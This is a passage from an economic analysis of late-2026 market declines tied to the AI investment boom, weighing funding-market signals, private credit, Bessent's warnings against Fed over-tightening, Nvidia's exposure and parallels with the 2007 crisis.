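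The most useful place to look for systemic stress is short-term funding markets, where banks and funds borrow for a day or a few weeks, and where lenders first refuse to renew loans when they suspect that someone is about to fail. Indirect evidence suggests these markets were working. On 18 November, Fed governor Christopher Waller was still arguing for a half-point rise in interest rates unless the Fed clearly signalled another rise in January, and three other officials said the fight against inflation wasn't over. Fed officials follow short-term funding closely and would hardly have talked this way if lenders had been pulling back. But they spoke two days before the second crash.

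Private credit is the hardest part of the financial system to check. The Fed reported that some funds were still limiting withdrawals in November, and these limits make it hard to tell how many investors want to leave. For example, a fund that pays out at most 5% of its assets each quarter will pay 5% whether investors ask for 6% or 20%. The withdrawal requests would show how worried investors are, if the fund publishes them. Many funds also value their loans only once a quarter, so investors won't see the effects of November's falls until the year-end valuations come out in early 2027.

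### Bessent's warning to the Federal Reserve

In the CBS interview, Bessent said that shares had begun to fall as Democrats moved ahead in the polls, and had fallen faster after the election because investors feared the party would slow the building of data centres. He also blamed Fed officials' calls for higher rates. He said many people believed the Fed might be making a mistake "if they over-tighten", and that there had already been "a substantial tightening in financial conditions", meaning that money had become harder or more expensive to raise.

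The election certainly explains much of the market's move on 5 November. His account of October is less convincing, because reports at the time cited the cost of AI investment and the prospect of share sales. He also left out Nvidia's troubles, although a week earlier he had publicly accused the company of a "culture of non-compliance" and demanded answers within ten days.

The Fed's policy rate then stood between 3.75% and 4% after a rise in September, according to 林微萱 (2026) in *財長示警別過度緊縮 聯準會鷹派不退*. After the inflation figures of 10 November, traders fully priced in a quarter-point rise in December, but they became less sure after the crash of 20 November. The Fed's next decision is due on 9 December.

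Bessent's warning was much the same argument he had made on 13 November, a week before the second crash. According to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Excessive Rate Hikes Would Be Inappropriate* (2026), he said then that the energy shock from Iran was fading and that large rate rises would be inappropriate. Trump had repeatedly urged the Fed to cut rates, so Bessent had reasons to oppose a rise whatever markets did. The warning is therefore not clear evidence of a retreat from his October confidence. It looks more like one in Bloomberg's account, as relayed by 凤凰网财经, which has him pointing to signs of fragility in the financial system, but his actual words about tighter conditions were milder.

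The two positions are compatible. Higher rates can cause a recession even when a country's banks are sound, and the harm Bessent warned of was to the economy. When the interviewer asked whether Nvidia's financing of its own customers could cause wider damage if something went wrong, he said no, because Nvidia was extremely profitable and demand for its chips was almost unlimited. This was again an argument from profits, and it was weaker in November than in October because he himself had raised the possibility that Nvidia used illicit sales to inflate its revenue.

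In the same interview, Bessent also accepted that Nvidia was central to the AI industry and said it should answer quickly for that reason. In October he had played down the neoclouds because they were small, but that reasoning doesn't apply to Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, invests in its customers and guarantees some of their obligations.

His emphasis on interest rates is in some tension with his dismissal of bubble fears. Goldman expects about $740 billion of AI-related borrowing in 2027, counting only the largest companies and project finance. If a half-point rise by the Fed were passed on in full to all of that borrowing, borrowers would pay $3.7 billion more a year, which the hyperscalers could easily afford. Rate rises could do much more harm by lowering share prices or leading lenders to abandon the neoclouds, but someone who worries about those effects must think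 the boom is at least somewhat sensitive to a loss of confidence.

### What a 10% fall can't test

Debt usually does no visible harm until losses reach a certain size. An investor who borrowed $50 to buy $100 of shares still has money left after a 40% fall. One who borrowed $80 is wiped out by a 20% fall, and one who borrowed $90 by a 10% fall. The S&P 500 did not quite fall 10% in November, so the decline could have wiped out only investors who had borrowed more than 90% of the price or held much riskier shares. By contrast, the Nasdaq fell 78% after the dotcom bubble.

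The autumn's share falls also put much more strain on shareholders than on lenders. CoreWeave's swaps show that investors feared a default, but the market reports from October and November describe falling prices and higher borrowing costs, not widespread defaults.

The autumn of 2007 shows that a share fall can come months before the worst of a financial crisis. The S&P 500 peaked on 9 October that year and had fallen about 10% by 26 November, almost the same drop as in autumn 2026 and at almost the same time of year. Most people could still borrow and the large banks were all open, but Lehman Brothers failed ten months later.

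That comparison is also somewhat reassuring. Short-term funding markets were already under obvious strain in November 2007, and banks had been charging each other unusually high rates since August. Investment-grade spreads had also risen a lot, whereas in November 2026 they hardly moved. If an AI crisis developed in the same way, the price of credit would probably give some warning before a large lender failed. However, much of the AI industry's riskier debt is in private loans, which have no market price to provide that warning.

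The Fed might also find it harder to help next time. When it bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in March 2020, inflation was low and falling, so it could cut interest rates as well. In late 2026 it was raising rates to bring inflation down. Central banks can buy bonds while fighting inflation for a while. The Bank of England did so for about two weeks in 2022, with inflation near 10%, to stop forced selling by pension funds. But it was dealing with one type of fund and one type of bond, and it could stop once the funds had raised cash, whereas losses on empty data centres would last longer.
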